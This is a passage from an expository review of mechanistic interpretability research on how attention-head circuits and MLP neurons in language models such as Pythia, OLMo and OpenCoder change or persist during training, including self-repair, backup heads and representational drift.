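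If the heads change, the model might be solving the task in a new way. Tigges and colleagues tested this for IOI, where the algorithm is best understood. They first worked out how Pythia-160M does the task at the end of training, following Wang and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 small. They found the same three main steps as in GPT-2 small.

They then measured, for each step, what share of the effect came from heads of the expected type.

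| Step | Which heads count as the expected type | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heads → output | Copy score or copy-suppression score above 10% | Above 70% |
| S-inhibition heads → name-movers | Ablating the head weakens the name-movers' contribution, lowers their attention to the right name and raises their attention to the giver | Generally above 50% |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads → S-inhibition heads | Above-average induction or duplicate-token score, confirmed by looking at attention patterns | Generally above 50% |

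After all the head types had appeared, they computed the shares at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M and at about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models, up to 2.8B. They left out Pythia-70M because it never learns the task. The shares stayed roughly level in every model and did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

This is evidence for persistence, because at least one share should have dropped if the model had switched to a quite different method, carried out by heads that fit none of these types. But the size of the shares depends on the thresholds, which Tigges and colleagues set by hand.

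The copy-suppression score shows how low the bar is. To compute it, McDougall and colleagues remove everything a head does except copy suppression, and measure how far the model's predictions move. They compare this with how far the predictions move when they replace the head's whole output with its average:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{average output}}}$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. If replacing the head's whole output moves the predictions by 0.10, and keeping only the suppression moves them by 0.03, suppression explains 70% of what the head does. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small scores 76.9%. In the Pythia study, a head needed to score just over 10% to count as a suppression head.

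The threshold for name-movers is similarly lenient. It is far below the scores of GPT-2 small's name-movers, and some unremarkable heads might pass it. Tigges and colleagues accept that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that using the same ones at every checkpoint still allows a fair comparison. They also report that only a small set of heads passed and that these had most of the direct effect. These points are a good defence of the flat curves but a weaker one of the 70% figure, which a stricter threshold could lower.

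The unexplained part also grows with each step. If S-inhibition heads account for 60% of the effect on the name-movers, and known heads account for 60% of the effect on the S-inhibition heads, then only about 36% of the effect on the name-movers traces back through both steps to heads with known roles. The shares compare attention heads only with other attention heads, so they leave out MLP layers and might not reflect a shift of work from heads to MLPs.

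### Changes that the shares would miss

The first share counts name-mover and copy-suppression heads together, so it could stay at 70% even if a model came to rely more on one type and less on the other.

The share also does not distinguish heads that help from heads that hurt, because it uses the absolute size of each effect. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help with IOI in Pythia but hurt in GPT-2 small. The heads behave in broadly the same way in both models, but in Pythia both names are already strong candidates by the time the heads act, and the heads lower the one that has occurred more often, which is the wrong one. The share could stay the same even if a head switched from hurting to helping between two checkpoints.

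The third share has the same problem, even among the Pythia models. The circuits in the larger models have duplicate-token heads, but the circuit in Pythia-160M does not. Duplicate-token and induction heads can both signal that a name has occurred before, but they attend to different positions to do it. The share includes both types, so it does not distinguish between them.

The algorithm is therefore the same across sizes only if we describe it coarsely. All the models find the repeated name, avoid it and output the other one. The more detailed description "use induction heads to find the repeated name" fits Pythia-160M but is incomplete for the others.

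The signal that the S-inhibition heads send could also change. It gives the name-movers both the name to avoid and that name's position in the sentence, and training could make the model depend more on the position and less on the name. The second share would not have to change, because the same heads would still have a large effect on the name-movers. But the model would make different mistakes, for example on sentences with an unusual word order.

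A more demanding test would copy the S-inhibition heads' output from one checkpoint into another and check whether the name-movers still avoid the repeated name. If they did, that would be strong evidence that the two checkpoints compute the same thing, but a failure would be harder to interpret because training might have changed only how the model encodes the signal.

So the ratios support the claim that the same broad types of head continue to have most of the measured effect at the same three steps, but not that the computation is unchanged. They also cover just one of the four tasks. For greater-than, Tigges and colleagues followed the relevant heads but did not compute such ratios, and much of that circuit consists of MLPs whose general behaviour nobody understands well. The paper describes the circuits for the pronoun and agreement tasks as mostly MLPs too, with little activity in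 attention heads. For these three tasks, it shows that behaviour stays steady while the circuits change, but it does not test whether the algorithm persists.

Makou and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that different edges need not mean a different mechanism on subject–verb agreement too. In a smaller version of their word-frequency experiment, they found different circuits for rare and common words in all five Pythia models. But the edges specific to one group still worked broadly on the others, and the edges that most groups shared recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. However, they compared prompts in finished models, not checkpoints.

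### How much the circuits overlap

For all four tasks, Tigges and colleagues also compared the circuits' components using Jaccard similarity. In their main curves, which average over earlier checkpoints, the circuits mostly stabilized after the model had learned the task. Larger models had more stable circuits. Exceptions included large changes late in training.

Averaging hides much of the change in the circuits. In direct comparisons between each checkpoint's circuit and the final one, similarity tended to rise over time but fluctuated throughout, with some components changing at every checkpoint. The weighted similarity of edges also rose, and stayed high towards the end.

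Tigges and colleagues read this as a slow drift towards the final circuit, with components swapping along the way. The weighted curve also fits a suggestion by Méloux and colleagues that weighting edges might reveal a stable core beneath a changing periphery. However, the upward trend does not by itself show that the circuit has settled. Any circuit that changes gradually will resemble its final state more as the end approaches, even if it would have kept changing at the same rate in a longer run. A better test is whether checkpoints a fixed distance apart become more similar as training proceeds.

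Tigges and colleagues used one set of 70 prompts for IOI, and found that larger sets did not give significantly better results. They also do not report how much the circuit at a single checkpoint changes when the prompts change, so there is no noise floor to compare with the changes between checkpoints. If the same prompts are used at every checkpoint, some of the sampling error will cancel out, but borderline heads can still enter or leave the circuit because of noise.

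Wu and colleagues show that some of this instability comes from EAP-IG itself. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement) and searched for circuits in Pythia-160M, Pythia-2.8B and two GPT-2 models. Their alternative scoring method, CEAP, replaces EAP-IG's plain average of gradients with one that gives more weight to points where the activation changes more. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and sometimes more, with similar faithfulness. Some of the turnover in the Pythia curves could therefore come from the method.

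The overlap curves for components are weaker evidence of turnover than the histories of heads 4.6 and 5.9. Unlike the role scores for single heads, the curves depend at every checkpoint on a close decision about which edges to keep.

### Circuit size and model size

Larger models needed larger circuits to reach the same 80% of performance. The correlation between circuit size and model size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. On IOI, Pythia-70M had the fewest components in its circuit and Pythia-2.8B the most. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads perform the same function in larger models, and that the extra heads do not necessarily become more specialised.

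A simpler reason for part of this may be that most of the larger models have more heads to choose from, so a circuit can grow in absolute terms while making up a smaller share of the model. A single correlation with model size cannot show whether the number of parameters or the number of heads matters. Pythia-1B would help to separate the two effects because it has fewer heads than Pythia-160M.

Circuit size also varied a lot during training, even while the three IOI shares stayed level. Some of this variation may come from the search method. A binary search reliably finds the smallest sufficient circuit only if performance rises steadily as edges are added, but some high-scoring edges make the right answer less likely. Adding one can push a circuit back below 80%, so the search may miss a smaller circuit that would have passed. The number of components is therefore one of the least useful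 parts of an analysis of a small model to reuse, and the types of head and the order in which they act are a better starting point.

Tigges and colleagues used tasks simple enough for small models, and they think that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer, may well show different trends. They did not study fine-tuned models. All their models come from one family, so the agreement between sizes may be partly due to their shared basic design and training set-up. *Architecture, Not Scale* compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose attention heads share keys and values in groups, and found far more concentrated circuits in Qwen at comparable sizes, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

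## Attention heads that give up or take over a role during training

Heads 4.6 and 5.9 of Pythia-160M lost their roles long after the model had learned the tasks, but two heads in one small model are weak evidence of how common this is. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed induction heads through the training of three larger models. In two of them, more than half of the first induction heads had lost the induction pattern by the end.

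### Induction heads in three models

The models are Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which were trained on about 0.3, 3 and 5 trillion tokens respectively. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 64 MLPs but sends each token through only eight, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. Its attention heads are standard.

Xu examined up to ten checkpoints of each model, spaced more closely early in training, and ran each one on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, in which a pair A B occurs once and A then appears again. Xu divided each head's attention from the second A to B by a baseline for the other positions, and counted the head as part of the induction circuit if this ratio, its selectivity, was at least 50. A head can reach 50 with roughly a fifth of its attention on B.

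Xu screened every head again at each checkpoint. Tracing only the final heads back through training would have shown when they began performing the role, but would have missed other heads that performed it earlier and then stopped. The table compares the final circuit with the circuit at formation, which is the set of heads that pass the screen at the first checkpoint where any head does. The head counts are derived from Xu's figures.

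| Model | Heads at formation | Heads at the end | Heads in both | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

Xu also reports that the screen finds two-thirds of the final circuit within the first 0.3–2% of training. Pythia 1B shows how this is compatible with the previous result. At about 6 billion tokens, two of its three final heads already passed the screen (67% recall), but so did three other heads that later dropped out. The early and final circuits therefore share two of six distinct heads. Someone studying that early checkpoint could not have told which of the five heads would stay.

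OLMo has the same Jaccard similarity as Pythia for a different reason. Its one early head stayed and two more joined, one of them not until the final checkpoint. Comparing only the first and last circuits hides some changes. Three OLMo heads passed the screen at 23 billion tokens, when one of the three heads in the final circuit had not yet joined, so at least one other head must have passed the screen and later failed it.

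With circuits this small, one borderline head changes the result a lot. Head 12.8, the last to join OLMo's circuit, ended with a selectivity of 56. Had it ended at 49, below the threshold, the Jaccard similarity would have been 0.5 instead of 0.33. Thresholds between 30 and 100 gave similarities from 0.2 to 0.5. The largest changes, however, were well beyond borderline. In OLMoE, the two most selective heads at formation were 7.15, which fell from 165 to 3, and 6.1, which fell from 156 to 1. Noise cannot explain drops of that size, because when Xu measured attention to random positions instead of B in Pythia 1B, 99% of the values stayed below about 2 at all five checkpoints tested.

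Each model comes from a single training run. The turnover in all three models is informative, but which heads left and which joined probably depends on the particular run.

### What became of the heads that left

Many attention heads become attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Xu counted an increase from 7 to 63 sinks in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. In all three models, no head that became a sink ever stopped being one. In OLMo, the share of heads classed as sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, yet the early induction head kept its role.

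A head that no longer shows the induction pattern may still help with induction. To check, Xu set the outputs of selected heads to zero and measured the change in accuracy on the random-token test, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | What they had become by the end | Change at formation | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, the three that left | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
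| OLMoE, the three that left | Two duplicate-token heads, one sink | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, 6.1 alone | Duplicate-token head | not given | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, 10.2 alone | Attention sink | not given | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, the late arrivals | Induction heads | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMoE, 3.15 alone | Always a duplicate-token head | not given | −3.2 |

The heads that became sinks had stopped mattering. Head 6.1 still mattered, although its induction selectivity had fallen to 1 and it now attended from the second A to the first A instead of to B. OLMoE contains both kinds of case, so the difference between an ordinary transformer and a mixture of experts cannot be the explanation.

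Xu interprets finding the earlier occurrence as one step of induction, so on this reading head 6.1 changed roles but stayed in the same circuit. Head 3.15 supports this. It was never an induction head, but removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points, while removing random heads from its layer lowered it by about 0.5. Judged by attention patterns alone, 6.1 would have appeared to leave the circuit.

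The ablations do not show where the duplicate-token heads send their information. In the simplest account of induction, a previous-token head supplies the information the induction head needs, and no duplicate-token head is involved. Path patching from head 6.1 to the remaining induction heads would show whether head 6.1 feeds them. Only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way, so it is also unclear how common the change is.

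Pythia's ability, as measured by the test that defines this circuit, declined while its heads were changing. Removing three heads lowered its score by 10.2 points at formation, so the model must have scored at least 10% then. At the end of training it scored about 4%. The drop may not matter in practice, because the test uses random tokens, which are unlike ordinary text. The low final score also makes single comparisons unreliable, so Xu compared each final result with four to eight random sets of heads.

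### Cases in which the heads kept their role

A circuit can survive further training. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) applied the same screen to a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design, trained on a sample of the web corpus FineWeb. When training continued on OpenWebText, another web corpus, all five induction heads kept their role and no new ones joined, so the sets of heads before and after had a Jaccard similarity of 1.00.

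This test starts from a circuit that had already formed, whereas the comparisons in the larger models start at formation, when the circuit may still be changing. The two corpora are also similar, so switching between them put little pressure on the model to change how it continues repeated text. A switch to source code or another language would be a harder test. Still, the result rules out the claim that any substantial further training changes which heads perform which roles.

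*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a second stable case, in a much smaller model with 14 million parameters. It tracked several induction heads while changing the training data to strengthen or weaken them. Some heads responded more than others, but all of them remained induction heads and no other head became one. The paper suggests that circuits are more rigid in small models. This appears to conflict with the Pythia study by Tigges and colleagues, where larger models had more stable circuits. However, the two studies measure stability differently and cover too few models to establish a trend with size in either direction.

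### Agreement, factual recall and brackets

The clearest record of one head replacing another comes from subject–verb agreement. Yao and colleagues gave Pythia-1B pairs of sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and tested every head at the position just before the verb. They measured how much of the preference for the right verb form disappeared when they replaced the head's output with its average, and how far the preference shifted towards the wrong form when they replaced it with the head's output from the other opening in the pair. A head's score is the lower of the two percentages.

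| Training step | Tokens | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 17 billion | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 38 billion | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 105 billion | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The model chose the right verb for both sentences of a pair 99.0% of the time at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. Between those checkpoints, head 13.7 replaced head 15.7 as the main carrier of the number signal, and many of the neurons that feed these heads or read from them switched too. The change took tens of billions of tokens, and both heads carried the signal for much of that time.

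The connections changed along with the head. Heads 15.7 and 15.2 read the grammatical number almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, 13.7 also read a good part of it from the preposition, so earlier components must have already moved the information there. At a coarse level, the algorithm still fetches the subject's number and then chooses the verb form, but the information takes a different route.

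Yao and colleagues also studied ten training runs of Pythia-410M with the same design but different random seeds, using the same task for each. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the leading head changed in six of the ten runs. The loss jumped suddenly in two of those six, and excluding them leaves four changes in eight runs. In one run, head 22.7 had a strong early lead, scoring 85.0% at step 2,000, but head 16.13 led at the end with 48.6%. In another, head 20.15 led throughout and rose from 80.4% to 87.6%.

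For factual recall, the evidence covers more heads but is less direct. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the 1,024 attention heads of OLMo-7B across 40 checkpoints on prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of". Activation patching would have taken too much compute at this scale, so they used information flow routes, a method that works backwards from the output and keeps each connection whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold.

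They then sorted heads by how widely each one contributes. A general head contributes across all the tokens of the sentences, a relation-answer head contributes to the answers for one kind of fact (such as capitals), and an answer-specific head contributes to the answer for a single fact. These labels describe only where a head is active, so a head could keep its label while changing what it computes.

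The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 during training. A general head had a 95% chance of staying general from one checkpoint to the next, usually about 21 billion tokens later. An answer-specific head had only a 48% chance of keeping its label and a 29% chance of becoming inactive.

Hakimi and colleagues also point out that the answer-specific heads at the last checkpoint before the final model had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 with the final ones. This need not mean that the heads changed rapidly at the very end of training, because more than two-thirds of training lies between that checkpoint, at 838 billion tokens, and the final model, at about 2.7 trillion.

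Some of the faster switching probably comes from the threshold. A head counts as answer-specific if it contributes to one fact's answer, which may be only a token or two long, so a slight change in the head's contribution can add or remove the label. General heads' contributions are averaged over all 160 facts, so these heads would look steadier even if every head were equally noisy. Hakimi and colleagues checked that other thresholds gave the same overall trends but do not report how much the labels vary at a single checkpoint. They give a similar warning about the MLP layers, which appeared more stable than the heads. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and treating them as one unit makes the layer likely to count as general whatever its neurons do.

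In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) used edge attribution to track how models represent who did what to whom. They found that 89–92% of the attribution lay within 28 components, and that the circuits emerged through gradual refinement, with no sudden transition. They describe no clear replacement of one component by another, but a concentrated circuit can still exchange its members, so the result is better evidence that the changes were gradual than that they were few.

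Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets. Their circuit has 26 components. Heads 7.2, 7.4, 7.5, 9.4 and 14.1 read which type of bracket must close next. Ji and colleagues removed each of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers in turn at all 154 checkpoints. They also measured how sensitive the predictions were to small changes in each component's weights.

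As a circuit component's causal effect grew, the predictions became more sensitive to its weights (the median correlation between the changes was 0.56). The number of independent directions in which its weights mattered was almost uncorrelated with the effect (0.09). Ji and colleagues conclude that these components became more important by strengthening what they already did. This fits heads that settle into a role and keep it, as the layer-7 heads may have done, but the evidence is indirect. Showing that their role stayed the same would require testing what those heads read at earlier checkpoints.

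### Self-repair and backup heads

Self-repair is the obvious candidate to explain how a model keeps a behaviour after losing a head that the behaviour depended on. When researchers remove a component, later components often change their output in ways that limit the damage. The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small are the best-known case. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the hydra effect.

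Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to normalization. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so removing one large contribution can enlarge the others. They traced another part to a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

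Self-repair can also make a useful head look useless in an ablation. It is fairly unlikely to have done so for Xu's sinks in Pythia, because Xu removed all three together and their attention had visibly moved to the first token. Single ablations were misleading in Pythia-1B's first layer, where Ji and colleagues found that removing all eight heads at once did far more damage than the eight separate removals added together.

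Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components already work against the main component in the intact model, and that removing the main one just releases this opposition. They dispute the picture of a "backup" as a spare part that switches on when the main one fails.

To test the idea they varied a component's signal in steps instead of deleting it. On IOI, they took the outputs of name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 on a prompt and on the same prompt with the two names exchanged, then set the heads to values between these two. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal output, 0 for the midpoint, which favours neither name, and −1 for the output from the other prompt. They then measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

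$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

"Own" is the part of the head's contribution that does not depend on the name-movers, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the head responds to them. Suppose "own" is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is −0.3. In the normal run the head contributes −0.2, which works slightly against the right answer. It contributes +0.1 at the midpoint and +0.4 with the signal fully reversed. An experimenter who saw only the first two values would think the head had begun acting as a backup. A real backup head would stay at −0.2 until the signal was nearly gone and then jump.

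Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond to the main components. Seven of them responded linearly, all with a negative slope, including five of the seven backup heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the steepest backup head, 11.2. On a different task, judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 smaller units in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters also responded linearly to the main components. Of these, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it.

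This is good evidence against a sudden switch within the tested range, but it is weaker as a full account of the original backup result. The doses used to check the lines fell between those used to fit them, so other smooth curves might fit as well. Without the measurement from the normal run, two of the seven IOI heads no longer qualified, and one head that the name-movers cannot affect did qualify. Ahmad and colleagues also calculated that, for head 9.6, ordinary average ablation fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on their scale for 40% of prompt pairs. The straight line no longer holds outside that range. Most of the backup heads' slopes are small, so much of the measured response comes from head 10.7 relaxing, which McDougall and colleagues had already explained.

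### From one run of the model to billions of tokens

Under either interpretation, self-repair involves no change to the weights, and it disappears if the researcher restores the missing output. When head 13.7 replaced head 15.7 in Pythia-1B, the weights had changed, and each head behaved differently on ordinary prompts with nothing removed. Self-repair can explain why a model tolerates the loss of a head, but it does not by itself explain why training weakens that head and strengthens another.

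If other heads compensate for a weakened one, they may permanently replace it over many updates. The model's predictions barely get worse, so the loss gradient does little to restore the weakened head, and its weights can drift or take on another function. Any remaining error favours updates that strengthen the compensating heads.

The head histories only partly fit this explanation. OLMoE's late-joining heads had some effect on induction from the start. Removing them at formation lowered induction by 1.7 points, and one of them, head 9.8, already had half the selectivity required to pass the screen, so they could have been partial backups. But OLMo's head 12.8 began with a selectivity of 1, which means it showed no sign of the induction pattern. And in Pythia-1B, head 13.7 was already gaining influence between steps 2,000 and 5,000, while head 15.7 was still at full strength. A head that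 only compensates for a failure should not gain influence before anything has failed. The timing looks more like two routes working in parallel, with training gradually favouring one of them.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. Removing head 15.7 at step 2,000 would show whether head 13.7 could already compensate. Resuming training from that checkpoint with 15.7's weights frozen would show whether 13.7 grows anyway. If it did, its growth could not be a response to 15.7's decline.

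## Neurons that change while predictions stay the same

In Pythia-1B, subject–verb agreement moved from one attention head to another while the model kept choosing the right verb. Neurons show a similar change, on a larger scale and for much longer. Wilam followed 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop, the function `len` and the list comprehension, through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. Where a construct's grammar dictates what comes next, the model's predictions stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the neurons that respond most to each construct were still changing at the end.

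Wilam chose these neurons by how strongly they respond to a construct, not by patching, so they are not a circuit of the kind discussed so far. Wilam tested the effect of removing them for only 16 of the 169 constructs. For the other 153, the result shows only which neurons respond, and the model may not depend on them.

### Choosing and measuring the neurons

OpenCoder-1.5B has 147,456 MLP neurons. For each construct, Wilam generated two sets of prompts. In set A the construct has its normal role, as in `for x in range(n):`. In set B the same word appears where it does not start a loop, for example in a comment, a string or a name. A neuron's score is the difference between its average responses to the two sets:

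$$\text{score} = \bar z_A - \bar z_B, \qquad z = \frac{a - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation at the construct's first token, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and spread of its activation at similar positions in ordinary code. If a neuron averages 1.4 on loops and 0.6 on comments, and its spread in ordinary code is 0.4, its score is 2. Subtracting the average for set B removes neurons that respond only to the word. The highest-scoring 5%, or 7,373 neurons, are the construct's carriers.

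Wilam remeasured $\sigma_0$ at each checkpoint, so a neuron can drop out of the set just because its activity on ordinary code became more variable. The choice of scale also matters, since Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found that coarser definitions of "similar positions" pick out partly different neurons. However, the one coarser definition tried on the training record changed the measured turnover by at most half a percentage point.

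The record covers 35 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens, all at a constant learning rate. Repeating a measurement with new names and surrounding code replaces about 16% of the carriers, which is the noise floor. Two random sets would share only 5% of their members.

### Three timescales

Wilam measured behaviour by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token. It was measured at positions where grammar largely fixes the next token, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Only 16 constructs have such positions, and these constructs provide 24 loss curves. Between 4.2 and 84 billion tokens, 15 of the curves fell, six were flat and three rose. After 84 billion, 20 were flat, four rose and none fell.

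"Settled" here means only that the model had finished learning the fixed grammar of these constructs. Its loss on the training corpus kept falling, and it had not finished learning how programmers use the constructs. It could still improve, for example, at predicting where a loop variable would appear again.

To measure how much the model relies on the carriers, Wilam set their activations to zero and compared the rise in loss with the rise from removing random sets of the same size. The median difference was 0.06 nats (units of loss using the natural logarithm) after 4.2 billion tokens, 0.25 after 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of training. An extra 0.40 nats cuts the right token's probability by about a third. For `try`, the difference reached 5.95 nats.

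The last two medians have 95% intervals of 0.03–0.66 and 0.10–0.70, so the evidence that reliance kept growing after 84 billion tokens is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Random sets are also a fairly weak baseline. For example, the carriers of the `for` loop are concentrated among neurons that also carry many other constructs, so removing them could do unusual damage that isn't specific to loops. Removing another construct's carriers, as Li and Subramani did with circuits for different tasks, would test this.

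The third timescale is that of changes in the carrier set, which show no sign of stopping. The table gives the share of carriers that left the set between two checkpoints, after subtracting the noise floor.

| Distance between checkpoints | Period | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | Up to 84 billion tokens | 54% | 19% |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | After 84 billion tokens | 40% | 30% |
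| 50,000–100,000 steps | After 84 billion tokens | 53% | 35% |

Turnover slowed throughout but stayed well above noise. Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at the end. The 5% cut-off does not explain these changes. Wilam found nearly the same relative rate of change at five other cut-offs, and a similar slowdown when comparing the scores of all neurons without a cut-off.

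### Would the study have detected settling?

Before reading the record, Wilam predicted that most carrier sets would stop changing. Under the original rule, a construct settled once the share of carriers it kept until a later checkpoint rose above a threshold, normally 70%, and stayed there. Twelve constructs seemed to settle at 1.53 trillion tokens, but only because checkpoints near the end of training can be compared only with close later ones, and close checkpoints share more carriers. After Wilam corrected the rule, no construct counted as settled.

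The rule may have found nothing because it was insensitive. To test this, Wilam altered the real turnover curves so that the carriers settled at a known point in training, added noise from other constructs' curves and applied the rule again. The rule detected at least 99% of abrupt settlings at every point tried, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected at least 99% of gradual settlings up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later. It found no false settlings in 338 unaltered curves.

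The test therefore rules out that the carriers abruptly stopped changing during most of the record, or gradually stopped early on. They may still have been slowly approaching a fixed set when training ended, which is consistent with the steady slowdown. "Never settles" is too strong because the record stops at 2 trillion tokens.

### Old carriers and returning neurons

If the final model's predictions still depended on the carriers from 84 billion tokens, turnover would only be a change in how neurons respond. Wilam tested this by removing these old sets from the final model for the 14 constructs that had one. The loss rose by a median of 0.14 nats more than when random sets were removed, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42. This effect was 0.28 nats smaller than the effect of removing the current carriers.

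Wilam concludes that whichever neurons are current carry the function. The comparison with the current set supports this, but the comparison with random sets is inconclusive. An estimate of 0.14 nats from 14 constructs doesn't rule out that the old carriers kept some of their function, and some of the effect may come from the 14% that never left or had come back.

Wilam counted 18 million departures of carriers from a construct's set between neighbouring checkpoints, and in 57% of them the neuron later returned to that set. The median absence was 10,000 steps. By comparison, 17% of the other neurons outside the set at the same moment joined later. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's score fell by more than the difference between its two measurements, so most departures were not noise at the boundary.

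The sets of neurons did not return to an earlier state. For 167 of the 169 constructs, each checkpoint's set was most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint. This rules out a model that switches back and forth between a few fixed sets. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, from which training keeps drawing a different sample.

The pool need not be a distinct group if each neuron's response to loops fluctuates around its own long-run average. Neurons with high averages would then often leave and re-enter the top 5%, while most neurons outside it would never get in. About a third of the neurons that left were still in the top 10%, which fits this simpler explanation.

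### Drift along directions that do not change the loss

Neuroscientists speak of representational drift when an animal goes on behaving as before but different neurons come to hold the information behind that behaviour. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out how ordinary training can cause it. Their network has no nonlinearity. A matrix $U$ turns the input $x$ into hidden activations, and a matrix $W$ turns those into the output. For any rotation $Q$,

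$$(WQ)(Q^{-1}U)\,x = WUx$$

so the hidden activations can rotate without any effect on the output, provided that the weights reading them rotate too. Suppose an input gives two hidden neurons the activations (5, 0), and the output weights are (1, 0). The output is 5. After a rotation, the activations might be (3, 4) and the weights (0.6, 0.8), and the output is still 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The second neuron, which was silent, now responds most.

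All these equally good solutions form a valley with a flat floor. Each training example pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, which knocks them a little way up the sides. The gradient brings them back down to the floor, but not to the point where they started, so they wander along it. For random inputs with $n$ dimensions, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derive the rate at which a representation drifts:

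$$D = \frac{1}{16}\,\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}\,(n-1)(n+2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Halving the learning rate makes drift eight times slower. Two of the three factors of $\eta$ come from the squared size of each step. The third comes from how far the noise pushes the weights up the sides, because the weights move along the floor only when they are off it. The theory also predicts slower drift for inputs that the network sees more often.

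OpenCoder does not show that last effect. The median rank correlation between how common a construct is and how many of its carriers stay was −0.07 at 19 early checkpoints and −0.03 late in training. Under the theory, drift should also be steady at a constant learning rate, but turnover slowed.

The weights of layer 12, the only layer Wilam examined this way, also slowed. If every step moved each weight by about $\eta$ in an independent random direction, $n$ steps would move it about $\eta\sqrt{n}$. Over 20,000–30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% of that distance early in training and only 30% late in training. Successive steps increasingly cancelled out, as in a random walk confined to a shrinking region. The weights of carriers moved about as far as those of the layer's other neurons.

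These results are evidence against completely free drift, but not against noise as a source of movement. The frequency test is also indirect. OpenCoder's training data, which included 607 programming languages, was not released, so Wilam estimated frequencies from public Python files. A transformer's MLP also has a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately, so most rotations would change the output. Any free movement has to come from other redundancy in the network.

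### The other candidate causes

Wilam considers four more explanations, which can operate together.

One possible explanation is that as the model learns new constructs, they take over neurons that carried earlier ones. Turnover was very slightly higher for constructs whose competitors were gaining neurons (a rank correlation of 0.09). But turnover did not track how quickly a layer ran out of unused neurons, and neurons that served many constructs changed least. We would expect the opposite if constructs were competing for neurons, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

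Neurons might also branch, as has been proposed for vision models, meaning that a neuron starts responding to related concepts while its original response fades. Neurons leaving one construct's set seemed to move towards constructs that share a token with it, but this pattern came from the prompts. The effect fell below chance when Wilam excluded pairs whose prompts gave them such a token in common.

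Weight decay, which shrinks weights even where the loss gradient is zero, probably contributes little. At its usual setting it would account for only a small part of the measured steps, and the three weight matrices in layer 12 grew by 81–89% over training. OpenCoder's developers did not publish their optimiser settings, so the actual strength of the weight decay is unknown.

Wilam's evidence most favours equivalent implementations, the view that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves among them. That would explain why predictions stay stable, why neurons return and why the weights remain in a confined region. Linear classifiers trained separately at each checkpoint could also tell set A from set B, with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at all three trained checkpoints Wilam tested. The information therefore remained available, but accuracy so close to the maximum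 could hide large changes in how the model encodes it.

The explanation fits partly because it makes few predictions that could have failed. It does not specify how many equivalent sets exist or why the region should shrink. It is also compatible with noise, which could cause the movement while the range of equivalent solutions limits it. Wilam did not directly test whether two carrier sets perform the same computation.

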